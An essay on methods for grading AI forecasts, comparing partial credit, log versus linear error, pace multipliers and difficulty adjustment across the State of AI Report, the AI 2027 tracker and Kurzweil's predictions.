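The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them a year later. The State of AI Report (2026) counts 69 graded predictions since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. It reports a success rate of 48% counting only full hits, and 57% with half credit for partials.

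| Rule | All 69 | Made in 2024 | Made in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only full hits count | 48% | 50% | 20% |
| A partial is worth half | 57% | 60% | 45% |
| A partial is as good as a hit | 67% | 70% | 70% |
| Partials are void | 59% | 63% | 40% |

Whether the forecasters did worse with their 2025 predictions than with their 2024 ones depends on how much credit a partly correct prediction gets. Their success rate fell by more than half if only full hits count, and by a quarter if partial successes get half credit. It didn't change if any partial success counts as a hit, because seven out of ten predictions were at least partly right in both years. A scorecard should always include the three counts so that readers can work out all of these results.

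Giving half credit makes two partials worth the same as one hit and one miss, which is hard to defend when partials differ so much. The State of AI Report defines a partial as a prediction that has the right direction but fails a specific condition, such as the size of an event or the company responsible. It gave a partial to a prediction that a Google breakthrough in quantum computing would lead to at least five new startups in quantum machine learning. The breakthrough happened, but there were only about four startups. It gave another to a prediction that an attack using deepfakes or AI agents would trigger the first emergency debate on AI security at NATO or the United Nations. AI risks did reach the Security Council, but the graders could not establish the prediction's central event, that an attack had triggered an emergency debate. Both predictions earned half a point, although the first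 was nearly right.

The full list of verdicts in the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) also has partials for things that hadn't happened yet. The forecasters predicted that opposition to data centres would sway certain elections in 2026, and they gave this a partial before the November vote, while it was still open. Two predictions from 2023 show how inconsistent the line between a partial and a miss can be. The forecasters gave a partial to the prediction that regulators or prosecutors would investigate a generative AI company over its role in the 2024 US election, commenting "Not yet, but there's still time." The other prediction, that somebody would spend over $1 billion training a single model, was a miss, although they suggested giving it another year.

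The boundary between partials and hits has the same problem. In 2021 the forecasters predicted that small hybrid models would match the record on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, with a tenth of the record-holder's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Google's MaxViT scored 89.53% against a record of 90.88%, with about a fifth of the parameters. It missed both conditions, which makes the prediction a partial by the published definition, but it was graded a hit because the model had "almost matched" the record.

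Regrading that prediction lowers the strict rate by 1.4 percentage points and the half-credit rate by 0.7. A middle category therefore reduces the effect of each disputed verdict on the score, but it gives graders two boundaries to argue about. The forecasters admit that they grade themselves, and they advise readers to treat partials with suspicion. They also print a one-line reason for every verdict, and an outsider could not have found any of these cases without those reasons.

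### Why "on track" is not a verdict

Scenario trackers often have more than three categories because many of their predictions are still open. In April 2026 the AI 2027 tracker listed 14 of its 53 predictions as confirmed, 3 as ahead, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as emerging and 9 as not yet testable. Its maker's headline figure was 51%, which counted the 27 predictions that were confirmed, ahead or on track. Counting only confirmed predictions gives 26%. Leaving out the emerging and not yet testable predictions, which have no definite status, gives 27 out of 31, or 87%.

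Dividing by 53 counts the emerging and untestable predictions as failures. Dividing by 31 leaves them out, which is reasonable only if they will eventually come true about as often as the others. That seems unlikely, since the scenario becomes more extreme as it goes on, and its most extreme events are among those nobody can test yet.

The more serious problem is that the numerator includes predictions graded "on track", which is a forecast by the grader rather than a resolution. Someone who calls a prediction for late 2027 on track in April 2026 means that it will probably come true. A probability would be better. If the grader gives each of the ten on-track predictions a 60% chance, the expected number of successes is six, and anyone can later calculate a Brier score for the grader as well as for the scenario.

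Early tallies also tend to make a forecaster look more accurate than they are. A prediction that something will happen by December 2027 can come true on any day before then, but it can't fail until the deadline. Suppose a forecaster makes 20 such predictions, and ten will eventually come true, five of them by April 2026. The tally at that point is five successes and no failures, even though ten of the predictions will fail. A grader can avoid this by counting each prediction only once its deadline arrives, even if the event has already happened.

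None of the tracker's six statuses means "false". The scenario's SWE-bench Verified forecast for mid-2025 failed, but the tracker's maker calls it the clearest example of a prediction running behind. A prediction with that status can still move to confirmed later. The maker also writes that most of the capability predictions are running behind, but only four predictions have that status. Four would be a majority only if the tracker had seven or fewer capability predictions. It is more likely that some of the slow ones are listed as "emerging", in which case the 87% is too high.

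### How far off is $60 billion?

A grader can measure how far off a numerical prediction was instead of choosing a category, but there is more than one way to measure this. In March 2026 a reader published a grading of Aschenbrenner's essays, with most of the analysis done by the chatbot Claude. It listed AI revenue as his clearest miss, because he had predicted an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026 and the best figure so far was about $60 billion. A commenter replied that being off by less than a factor of two "doesn't seem that bad", especially with months left before the deadline. The reader agreed that the rating was a bit harsh and changed the wording.

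On a linear scale, the prediction was $40 billion too high. That is 40% of the predicted figure or 67% of the actual one, so the grader also has to choose what to divide by. On a logarithmic scale, the error depends only on the ratio:

log₁₀(100 / 60) ≈ 0.22,

or a little over a fifth of an order of magnitude.

The choice between the two scales can change which forecast scores better. Suppose a sceptic had predicted $30 billion. The sceptic was off by $30 billion and Aschenbrenner by $40 billion, so the sceptic wins on the linear scale. But the sceptic was wrong by a factor of 2 and Aschenbrenner by a factor of 1.67, so Aschenbrenner wins on the logarithmic scale. Any rival prediction between $20 billion and $36 billion produces the same reversal.

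The logarithmic scale is better for judging Aschenbrenner's reasoning, because his argument is about quantities that grow by multiples, and revenue has grown that way too. A linear error measured against the forecast also favours people who predict high, because an overestimate can never be off by more than 100%, while an underestimate can be off by any amount. But the linear error matters more to a reader who wants to know whether it was safe to plan around the forecast. A company that had borrowed money expecting $100 billion would be $40 billion short.

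Either way, the March grade was provisional. The final grade should use the figure at the deadline, from a source the grader chose in advance.

Benchmark scores need a different comparison because they start well above zero and stop at 100%. A grader who awards credit for closeness should check whether the forecast came closer than a prediction of no change would have. The scenario predicted 85% on SWE-bench Verified, which was 10.5 points too high. The AI Futures Project gives the starting point as 72%, so the score rose 2.5 points, about a fifth of the predicted 13. A prediction of no change would have been off by only 2.5 points.

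### Ray Kurzweil grades himself

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil made predictions for 2009 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. He combined the first two groups to get a score of 86%.

Kurzweil mostly used "essentially correct" for predictions that would come true within a year or two. He defended the category by pointing to his $20,000 bet with the computing pioneer Mitch Kapor. Kurzweil wins if, by 2029, a computer passes the Turing test, which requires it to pass for a human in conversation. He argued that if this happens in 2033 instead, Kapor will win the money but Kurzweil's view of the future will still have been essentially right, because his critics think he is off by centuries.

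This is a fair point about who understood the technology better, but it applies to only 12 of the 147 predictions. Other graders allowed for delay and still gave Kurzweil much lower marks. Stuart Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) reported assessments by nine volunteers, who gave predictions until 2011 to come true. Armstrong split the predictions into 172 statements, and the volunteers made 531 assessments on a five-point scale from "true" to "false". They chose "true" or "weakly true" 42% of the time and "false" or "weakly false" 46% of the time. Volunteers on the website Youtopia assessed the same list more harshly, with 30% of assessments on the true side and 57% on the false side. They could pick which statements to assess, and most statements had only one assessor.

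Armstrong's instructions probably explain part of the gap between the volunteers' ratings and Kurzweil's. He told the volunteers to give ambiguous wording no benefit of the doubt and to judge each statement separately. Kurzweil read his own predictions much more generously. He predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies, linked in a "body LAN", and rated this essentially correct by counting the computers on a person's desk and noting that many devices contain more than one. He also rated as correct a prediction that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing, citing, among other things, jackets with hidden pockets for gadgets.

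In an earlier grading of the same book, Kurzweil counted 108 predictions and rated 89 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct, or 94% together, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010). His later count had 39 more predictions, and the number he rated only partially correct rose from 3 to 17. Even a lenient grader's total can change when he divides the same text into predictions differently.

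The programmer Dan Luu, who reviewed the records of well-known futurists in 2022, graded Kurzweil's predictions strictly as written and got a far lower figure. He used a list of predictions from Wikipedia instead of the book.

| Grader | Predictions | What counts as correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, first count | 108 | Entirely or essentially correct | 94% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 | Entirely or essentially correct | 86% |
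| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 | True or weakly true | 42% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 171 | True or weakly true | 30% |
| Luu | Wikipedia's list | Correct as written | 7% |

Some of the difference comes from the choice of predictions, especially in Luu's case. But another reader, who counted a prediction as correct only if every part was basically right, gave Kurzweil a score of 10–20%. That reader thought grading each sentence separately would raise the score.

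Categories can also change their meaning as people repeat them. In an interview with Fortune (2017), Kurzweil said that 78% of his predictions had been correct "exactly to the year". In 2010, that 78% had counted predictions that were true by the end of 2009, some of which may have come true years earlier. He had also insisted at the time that his predictions were for decades, not single years.

Armstrong later repeated the exercise with Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, using 34 volunteers, including Daniel Kokotajlo, to assess 105 statements. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* lists the results as 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% "cannot decide", 15% weakly false and 52% false. Kurzweil's score is 12% if only "true" counts as correct, 24% if "weakly true" also counts, and about 30% if the five answers are worth 1, ¾, ½, ¼ and 0 points.

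That last figure is misleading because 5 of the 30 points come from "cannot decide". That answer is in the middle of the scale, but a statement that nobody can judge isn't half true. Treating those answers as void lowers the score to 27%. The correction is small here but would be large for a forecaster who wrote mostly vague predictions.

### Are futurists' records acceptable?

*The track record of futurists seems fine* (2022), a post on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, responds to people who doubt that anyone can say anything useful about the distant future. It describes a project in which the consultancy Arb Research graded non-fiction predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky chose these three because they had thought seriously about technology but were famous for their fiction, so he wasn't selecting people for having been right. He says Arb spent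 about eight weeks finding predictions in old sources, and contractors helped score hundreds of them. Readers who found a mistake could earn $5 for each spreadsheet cell that Arb changed.

Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3’s predictive performance*, concluded that the writers' predictions "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

Arb's middle grade, "ambiguous", seems to have covered both unclear predictions and near misses. Heinlein predicted in 1949 that a continent-wide radar net, run by an electronic brain, would control all aircraft. Arb first marked this correct, then changed it to "ambiguous" when a reader objected, though the reader thought it was a plain miss. Another reader wanted a middle grade for Asimov's prediction that laser beams would carry communications, because fibre-optic cables do something similar. Arb refused because Asimov had meant beams through open air,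 as a replacement for radio. A prediction should be void if its wording is too unclear to judge, but there is a case for partial credit if the wording is clear and the event almost matches it. If a spreadsheet has only one middle grade, readers can't tell unclear predictions from near misses.

Luu reached a much more pessimistic conclusion than Karnofsky. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, but several had made predictions too vague or too distant to score. Among those he could score, the physicist Michio Kaku was right 3% of the time, Kurzweil 7% and Patrick Dixon 10%. Luu was lenient in one respect, since he gave credit even when an event happened for different reasons than the futurist had given.

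Luu's grading of the programmer Steve Yegge shows how much the grading rule affects the score. Yegge made nine predictions in 2004, mostly about the next five to ten years. Luu gave him 4.5 out of 9 (50%) for the predictions as written, but between 7 and 8 (roughly 80–90%) if being right about the direction was enough. A defender of AI 2027 who quotes a score for direction therefore shouldn't compare it with a sceptic's score for exact wording.

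Karnofsky and Luu may not disagree as much as their conclusions suggest. They looked at different people and had different purposes. Karnofsky wanted to refute the claim that long-range prediction is hopeless, which only requires thoughtful people to be right fairly often. Luu wanted to know whose methods to trust about the problems of the next 10 to 50 years, and somebody who is wrong nine times in ten is of little use for that. Luu also points out that a futurist who makes 500 predictions and gets 4% right still has 20 successes to advertise. A list of hits means very little unless the reader knows how many predictions the person made.

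Luu also asked more broadly how the world would look if a forecaster's whole vision had come true. For Kurzweil, he lists self-driving cars and a cure for paraplegia by 2010, and unlimited life expectancy soon afterwards. Yegge's imagined world is much closer to the real one, except that programming languages based on Lisp succeed in it. This method is subjective, but it is hard to game with trivial predictions because they barely change the imagined world.

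### Credit for almost being right

Forecasters whose predictions fail often say that the event nearly happened. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock tested whether such claims could make up for experts' poor scores. Nearly 300 experts had given him probabilities for political and economic events. The experts he called foxes, who drew on many ideas, did better than those he called hedgehogs, who explained everything with one big idea.

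When an expert argued that a forecast had been almost right, Tetlock's adjustment moved the outcome's value, normally 1 or 0, part of the way towards the forecast. For example, an expert who gave an 80% chance to an event that didn't happen would have a Brier score of 0.8² = 0.64. If the event came close enough to happening to count as 0.3, the score would improve to (0.8 − 0.3)² = 0.25.

The hedgehogs gained more from this than the foxes because they made such arguments, and other excuses, more often. The adjustment narrowed the gap between the groups but did not close it.

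Partial credit is fair only if it applies to everyone who forecast the event. The score of a rival who gave the same event a 10% chance would go from 0.01 to (0.1 − 0.3)² = 0.04, which is slightly worse. The rule should also cover predictions that only just came true, though forecasters rarely point this out about their own. Marcus, for example, predicted that no single AI system would solve more than four tasks. If a system had solved four and come close on two others, a grader who gives AI 2027 credit for near misses would have to take some credit away from Marcus.

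### Easy predictions

Part of AI 2027 describes how companies train a chatbot and give it a written document of goals and rules. The AI Futures Project concedes that this was already true when the scenario came out, and that "as predictions go, this was an easy one". The passage helps readers follow the story, but a grader who counts it as a successful prediction is giving credit for describing the present.

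Some predictions could fail but probably won't. At least four of the hits on the State of AI Report's list were predictions that little would change. For example, it predicted that Nvidia's challengers would not significantly weaken its position and that self-driving cars would remain mostly at the research stage. The forecasters point out that predicting nothing unusual "would score well and say nothing".

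Armstrong told his assessors to ignore how obvious a prediction was. Under his instructions for *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, the statement that people will breathe oxygen is true and counts as much as any other. This rule makes sense because a prediction can look obvious once it has come true. The statement with the best average grade was that the human underclass would still be an issue in 2019. Armstrong defended it by arguing that many people in 1999 expected utopian changes.

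If there is a record of what other people expected, it can measure the difficulty. Let *p* be the probability that others gave the prediction beforehand, and let the outcome be 1, ½ or 0. Then

credit = outcome − *p*.

This is what a forecaster would win or lose by betting on the prediction at fair odds.

| Probability others gave it | True | Half right | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | +0.05 | −0.45 | −0.95 |
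| 50% | +0.50 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 10% | +0.90 | +0.40 | −0.10 |

A prediction that was already true has a *p* of 1 and earns nothing. Ten easy successes earn 0.5 points in total, which is less than one hard success. The table also shows that getting half of a prediction right is a good result if the prediction was very surprising and a poor one if it was easy. A forecaster can't gain points by making wild claims at random, because if others are right that such claims come true one time in ten, the gains and losses cancel out.

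*p* is hard to find. The best sources are prediction markets and surveys from before the event, but they cover few of a scenario's sentences. In the discussion of Armstrong's results, one reader remembered marking in the margins of Kurzweil's book, while still at school, which predictions seemed right. A set of such copies would be more useful than arguing now about what was obvious in 1999. Without such records, a grader can at least separate out the predictions that were already true or nearly certain when they were made.

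Sceptics need the same treatment, since they often predict that something won't happen. The economist Bryan Caplan reports that he has won all 23 of his decided bets. Luu notes that Caplan generally takes the safe side of bets that other people shouldn't have made, and that this method can't predict a big change until the change is already very likely. But the odds of a bet reflect its difficulty. One of Caplan's bets was at 1-to-100 odds, so winning it earned him little, whereas most of the others were at even odds and deserve much more credit. A sceptic who predicts every year that AI won't transform the economy may also have a long run of successes, each worth very little if most people agreed, and then lose nearly a full point in the year the prediction fails.

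### Counting one thing several times

Splitting a sentence into claims makes it easier to grade, but it also determines how many points the sentence is worth. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first claim false and the second true. Kurzweil therefore gets one success out of two if the claims are graded separately, but none if they are graded together. The claim about local roads was hardly a prediction, since it only limited the claim about intelligent roads.

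Splitting can also hurt a forecaster. If three claims depend on a fourth and the fourth fails, one grader might count one miss and another four. A commenter in the same discussion gave the extreme example of someone predicting computer performance for 1,000 consecutive minutes. Those predictions would almost certainly succeed or fail together, so they amount to one prediction.

Kokotajlo and Lifland had a milder form of this problem, because 7 of their 15 numerical predictions for 2025 were about computing power. So they averaged their pace multipliers by category, which made the scenario look worse than averaging the individual predictions would have.

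A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much information such a group contains. If *n* predictions have an average correlation of *r*, they are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.8, the seven predictions about computing power would be worth 7 / 5.8, or about 1.2. The true correlation is unknown, and a grader would have to estimate it. A simpler rule is to give each group of closely related claims one point and divide it among them. Under that rule, the Slack sentence is worth one point however many claims the grader finds in it, and the failed claim about Slack costs the authors a quarter of a point.

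## What is a prediction worth if the event comes early or late?

A prediction can be right about everything except its date. In *AI 2027*, coding agents score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. Real agents probably reached that score about a year later. A grader who looks only at the deadline marks the prediction false, just as if no agent had ever reached that score. Kokotajlo and Lifland wanted to keep the information lost in this kind of grading, so they grade the scenario's numerical predictions by speed.

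### Measuring speed

The forecasters write a detailed trajectory, wait, and then check whether events are roughly following it or going in another direction. If events are following it, they estimate how fast, which gives them the pace multiplier, and speed up or slow down their forecast of the future to match.

The AI Futures Project keeps the calculations in a spreadsheet and explains the multiplier in its post only in words, which fit at least two formulas. One compares gains:

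pace = actual gain by a date / predicted gain by that date.

On SWE-bench Verified the story has a gain of 13 points by mid-2025, and the real gain was 2.5 points, so the pace is 2.5 / 13, or 0.19. The other formula compares times:

pace = time the story takes to reach a level / time the world takes to reach it.

In the story, valuations reach $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, six months after publication, so the pace is 2 / 6, or 0.33.

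Neither formula works for every prediction. In 2025 a grader couldn't use the time formula on SWE-bench Verified, because no model had reached 85% yet. The gain formula works poorly for valuations, because a private company's valuation stays the same for months and then jumps when the company sells shares. Lifland has since put the project's figure for valuation at 44%, so the project can't simply have divided two by six, which gives 33%.

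The formulas agree if the story's curve is a straight line, but many of the scenario's curves are not straight. Suppose a story has revenue growing tenfold in a year, from $1 billion to $10 billion, and actual revenue follows the same curve at half the speed. After a year, actual revenue is about $3.2 billion. The time formula gives 0.5, which is correct, because revenue in the story reached that level after six months. The gain formula gives 2.2 / 9, or about 0.24. Taking the logarithm of revenue before applying the gain formula fixes this, since the logarithm of 3.2 is about half that of 10.

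Benchmark scores flatten out near the top, which causes the opposite error. If a scenario predicts that the share of unsolved problems will halve every six months, progress at half that speed still produces two-thirds of the predicted gain in the first year.

A delay can also be turned into a pace. An event that comes one month late has a pace of 0.8 if the story placed it four months after publication (4 / 5), but 0.95 if the story placed it 21 months after (21 / 22). The reader who found events one month behind in the autumn of 2025 was therefore describing a pace of about 0.8, or 80%, which is not far from the 65% the authors announced a few months later. The remaining gap comes from the choice of items and the treatment of scores that fell short.

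### The gradings of February and August 2026

The February grading used data up to the end of 2025 and covered 15 numerical predictions. Averaging by category gave between 58% and 66%, depending on the type of average, and the authors announced "roughly 65%". Averaging over the individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

The difference comes mainly from the 7 of 15 predictions about computing power, which grew mostly on pace. If those seven had averaged exactly 1, the other eight would have averaged about 0.53. Kokotajlo and Lifland preferred the lower figures because most of their uncertainty is about how capable a model a given amount of computing power will produce, and they can track capability directly. That is a good reason for someone who wants to forecast capabilities, but a reader who wants to know how well the authors predict numbers in general has less reason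 to discount the predictions they got right.

In August the AI Futures Project graded the predictions again and found progress at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace. It had also changed the list of predictions. It removed old ones, in particular the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025, and dropped the computing budget of DeepCent, the scenario's leading Chinese company, for lack of data. It split uplift into two estimates, one for public models and one for models that companies use internally.

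The rise from 65% could come from faster progress, the new list, or both. To tell which, a grader would need four figures, and the report's headlines give only two of them.

| | Data to December 2025 | Data to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| February's list | 65% | ? |
| August's list | ? | 70–90% |

Comparing figures along a row would show how much the world sped up, and comparing them down a column would show how much changing the list of predictions matters. The headline figures allow only a diagonal comparison, which mixes the two effects. It is also unclear whether changing the list raises or lowers the average. Removing one prediction with a pace of 0.19 from 15 that average 0.75 raises the average to 0.79, but removing computing predictions that were on pace lowers it.

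A grader could reasonably drop expired predictions from an estimate of the current pace, because a missed benchmark target for mid-2025 becomes less relevant to the present every month. The miss still belongs in the scenario's record, so the grader could keep one list for the record, from which nothing is removed, and another for estimating the current pace.

Some of the rise was almost certainly real. Revenue kept growing ahead of the story, and by Lifland's account valuations had moved from 44% of the predicted pace to about on trend by the spring. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo had by then moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. (An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software.)

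If the whole rise from 65% to 80% was real, the pace increased by more than those figures suggest, because both are averages since April 2025. At 65%, the nine months to the end of 2025 covered 5.9 months of the story. At 80%, the 16.5 months to mid-August 2026 covered 13.2. The world would then have gone through 7.3 months of the story in the last 7.5 months, a pace of 98%. Using 70% for August gives a pace of 76% over those months, and using 90% gives 120%. So AI may no longer have been falling behind the story in 2026, even though the average since April 2025 was only 80%.

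### What happened after August

The newest comparison covers only how much Anthropic's own AI systems were speeding up its research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported on 10 November that METR had investigated this and estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and his colleagues converted this into a speed-up of about 1.7x due to AI, and placed it five months ahead of the scenario.

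November 2026 is 19 months after publication, so being five months ahead means a pace of about 24 / 19, or 1.26. This is remarkable because uplift, the related item, had been among the worst in February. But METR also wrote that it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3x to 3x, and the low end would probably put the world behind the scenario. The 1.7x figure is also not comparable with the 1.9x that the scenario depicts for the end of 2026, because 1.7x covers AI progress as a whole and 1.9x covers only software research.

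Outsiders can't fully check the estimate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi thinks the finding is right and had expected it, but notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. He also concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue that the rate of progress had not changed, apart from one jump at Claude Mythos Preview. The acceleration becomes clear only after adding Anthropic's unreleased models.

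Other evidence from the same autumn suggests slower progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's data on its staff's actual use of AI. From June to October, the length of task that the systems could handle with 80% reliability grew much more slowly than the AI 2027 path implies, and Naam sees the gap widening every month. Both findings could be correct, since one is about the speed of research at Anthropic and the other about the length of tasks at OpenAI. Naam's data don't refute the scenario's published curve, which was for METR's time horizon and so was based on test tasks with clear answers. But they do count against the scenario's account of AIs taking over long stretches of real work.

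### Stretching the calendar

The authors use the multiplier to adjust the dates in the rest of the story. January 2027 is 21 months after publication. At 65% of the depicted speed, those months take 21 / 0.65, or about 32 months, so the events of January 2027 would shift to December 2027. The story goes from automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, and by the same arithmetic that period would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

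In August the project wrote that a pace of 75% would bring the automated coder in mid-2027. This looks too early at first, because the scenario's superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, and stretching that date gives October. A footnote contains the calculation:

(2027 − 2025.25) × (1 / 0.75) + 2025.25 = 2027.58,

or about the beginning of August. The starting point is January 2027 instead of March. The likely reason is that Lifland regards an automated coder as a somewhat lower bar than a superhuman coder, so it would come a little earlier in the story.

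| Pace | Automated coder (January 2027 in the story) | Superhuman coder (March 2027) | End of the climb (December 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | March 2028 | June 2028 | November 2029 |
| 65% | December 2027 | March 2028 | June 2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | October 2027 | December 2028 |
| 90% | March 2027 | May 2027 | April 2028 |

The project's August range of 70–90% therefore covers dates for the automated coder from March to October 2027, about half a year. Choosing the wrong milestone adds an error of two or three months.

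All these dates assume that events keep a constant pace relative to the story's calendar. That assumption can hold even if progress accelerates once AIs speed up AI research. If the world goes through the same stages as the story, with the same help from AI at each stage, but every stage takes 50% longer, then the acceleration also takes 50% longer to arrive and the stretched calendar still gives the right dates.

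Adjusting a scenario's dates for a delay stops working if part of the process keeps to its own schedule regardless of the delay. Companies can't keep multiplying their data centres and staff at the rate of recent years, so a takeoff that is delayed long enough will happen after that growth has slowed. Kokotajlo and Lifland adjusted for this in February, which moved their range from late 2027–mid-2029 to mid-2028–mid-2030.

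The calendar will also be wrong if AI speeds up research less at a given stage than it does in the story. Suppose the last 12 months of a story contain three years of ordinary progress because AIs make research three times as fast. If real AIs make it only 1.5 times as fast, that progress will take 24 months, even if the world was exactly on schedule until then. Measurements from 2025 can't reveal this, because AI contributed little to research that year. A commenter on *Checking in on AI-2027* expected to agree with the technical side of the scenario until about the start of 2027, and to disagree once the model called Agent-2 essentially "closes the loop" and no longer needs human researchers. For this commenter, a pace of 1 through 2026 would hardly be evidence about the rest of the scenario.

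That post raised a related worry, that small delays might compound if progress depends on reaching certain thresholds at certain times, but argued that this probably wouldn't matter much because the story has no large research speed-up before 2026. That was reasonable for the delays of 2025. By November 2026, however, people were measuring the speed-up itself, and thezvi warned in *Quickly, There's No Time* that small changes in how fast an exponential accelerates can change the dates dramatically. An estimate like "mid-2027" should therefore carry a much wider margin than the spread between 70% and 90% suggests.

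### "Weeks, not months"

The longest public argument about lateness concerns AI 2027's prediction of an 85% score on SWE-bench Verified in August 2025. *Checking in on AI-2027* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82% on 29 September 2025, and calls this late by "weeks, not months". In the comments, Cole Wyeth and Aaron Staley calculated the delay differently.

| Calculation | In the story | In reality | Verdict |
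|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar delay, in the post | August | End of September, three points short | Weeks late |
| Time since publication, by the post's writer in a reply | 4 months | 5 months | 25% slower |
| Points gained per month, by Staley | 3 | 2 | 33% slower |
| Recent trend extended to 85%, by Staley | 5 months | Almost 13 months | Over 60% slower |

Part of the disagreement is about whether "August" means the start or the end of the month. The scenario came out on 3 April, so August begins four months later and ends five months later, while Sonnet 4.5 came out after almost six. Dividing the predicted time by the actual time gives a pace of 0.68 for the start of August and 0.85 for the end. The one-month ambiguity is a fifth or a quarter of the whole forecast period here, though it would hardly matter for a prediction about 2030.

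People also used the same percentage to mean different things. The post's writer called five months instead of four "25% slower", which is 25% more time but only a 20% lower speed. The writer then assumed that progress was 33% slower and moved the dramatic events of January 2027 from 21 months after publication to 28, or August 2027. But Staley used 33% to mean a reduction in speed, and pointed out that such a slowdown turns two years into three. At two-thirds of the speed, 21 months become 31.5, and the events move to November 2027. A pace multiplier avoids this confusion because 0.67 can only mean two-thirds of the speed.

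The lenient verdict had a more basic problem. In September 2025 no model had scored 85%, so the event was at least a month late, but nobody could know how late it would be. Wyeth expected a model to gain the missing three points in October or November. Staley noted that the best score had risen by only 1.8 points in the previous four months, and at that rate 85% was nearly seven months away.

A later comment in the same discussion, by someone who tracks the scenario's predictions, put the 85% at roughly 10–12 months after the mid-2025 target. The scores come from the companies themselves and from setups that are hard to compare, so the date is uncertain. Even so, Staley's gloomiest calculation came closest. Counting from publication, the final pace was somewhere between a fifth and a third. (OSWorld went better for the scenario, if one accepts the corrected version of the test, on which a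 system passed the target in early October.)

Wyeth also fairly objected that an error of a month or two isn't impressive when the forecast looked only a few months ahead. The post's writer answered that nobody else seemed to have published predictions for the same benchmarks at the time, so there was nothing to compare the error with. The survey that Epoch AI discusses provides a partial comparison. Its respondents made forecasts for the end of 2025, and their median for SWE-bench Verified was also too high, by seven points.

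### A line that started in the wrong place

The problematic figure was the 17% for uplift. The authors had estimated uplift in early 2025, when the story starts, before METR published its trial in which developers worked more slowly with AI tools. They lowered that estimate after the trial. In a reply on the AI Futures Project blog, they explained that they thought uplift had risen by the end of 2025 to about their original estimate for the start of the year, which meant almost no progress when measured from that original estimate.

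In an invented example, the story has uplift rising from 1.24x to 1.48x over nine months, and the authors now believe it actually rose from 1.04x to 1.28x. Their revised line has the predicted slope but is 0.2 lower.

| Starting point | Gain | Pace |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate, 1.24x | 0.04 of a predicted 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Revised estimate, 1.04x | 0.24 of a predicted 0.24 | 1.00 |

Both rows describe the same world but lead to different forecasts. At a pace of 0.17, the story's 21 months to January 2027 would take more than ten years. If the line is merely too low, the world will stay 7.5 months behind the story and reach the same point after 28.5 months.

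The authors say the slope was similar to what they had expected. In August they added that the world really is behind schedule in the way the revision reflects, but that a pace describes this less naturally than it describes the other items. That seems right. The scenario was wrong about how useful AI already was in April 2025, and a grader should count this as an error. But the error was about the state of AI at that time, and including 0.17 in an average used to stretch the calendar treats it as a permanent slowdown.

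Authors might be able to improve any grade by revising the starting point downwards. This revision is more credible because it followed another organisation's published experiment and hurt the authors' grade before it helped their defence. It would be less credible if they revised only the starting points that made them look slow.

Poor measurements are harder to deal with. The August post cites a METR study that found a coding uplift of between 1.04x and 1.2x, which METR considers biased downward because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. It also cites an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff that averaged 4x, which the authors suspect is too high. Kokotajlo's estimate is 2x. These estimates vary so widely that a pace multiplier to two decimal places means very little, and a grader might do better to report uplift separately with a range.

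### Early arrivals are errors too

A prediction that misses by a year is equally wrong whether the event comes early or late, though forecasters seldom apologise when it comes early. An early event can matter more, because people who planned around the predicted date have less time to prepare.

Two events in Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario clearly came early. He placed the struggle over chips between the United States and China in 2024, but the American government imposed sweeping export controls on advanced chips in October 2022. He expected AIs to match human experts at Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta announced in November 2022 that its system Cicero had ranked in the top tenth of players in an online league. Counting from August 2021, the first event came two to three times as fast as in the scenario, and the second about three times as fast. Both happened "by" the stated year, but the scenario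 placed each in a particular year, and a grader should consider that before counting them as successes.

Mythos is harder to grade because it could match either of two passages in *AI 2027*. Anthropic announced in April 2026, 12 months after the scenario appeared, that Mythos had found thousands of serious software flaws. One tracker of the scenario matches this with Agent-2 in early 2027, about 21 months after publication, which makes the event most of a year early and gives a pace of 1.75. But the story already describes Agent-1 as a good hacker in late 2025. Matched with that passage, Mythos was a few months late, with a pace of about 0.75. "Early" is the more plausible grade, because the earlier passage is about a general skill and the scale of what Mythos found fits Agent-2 better, but the grader still has to name the passage used.

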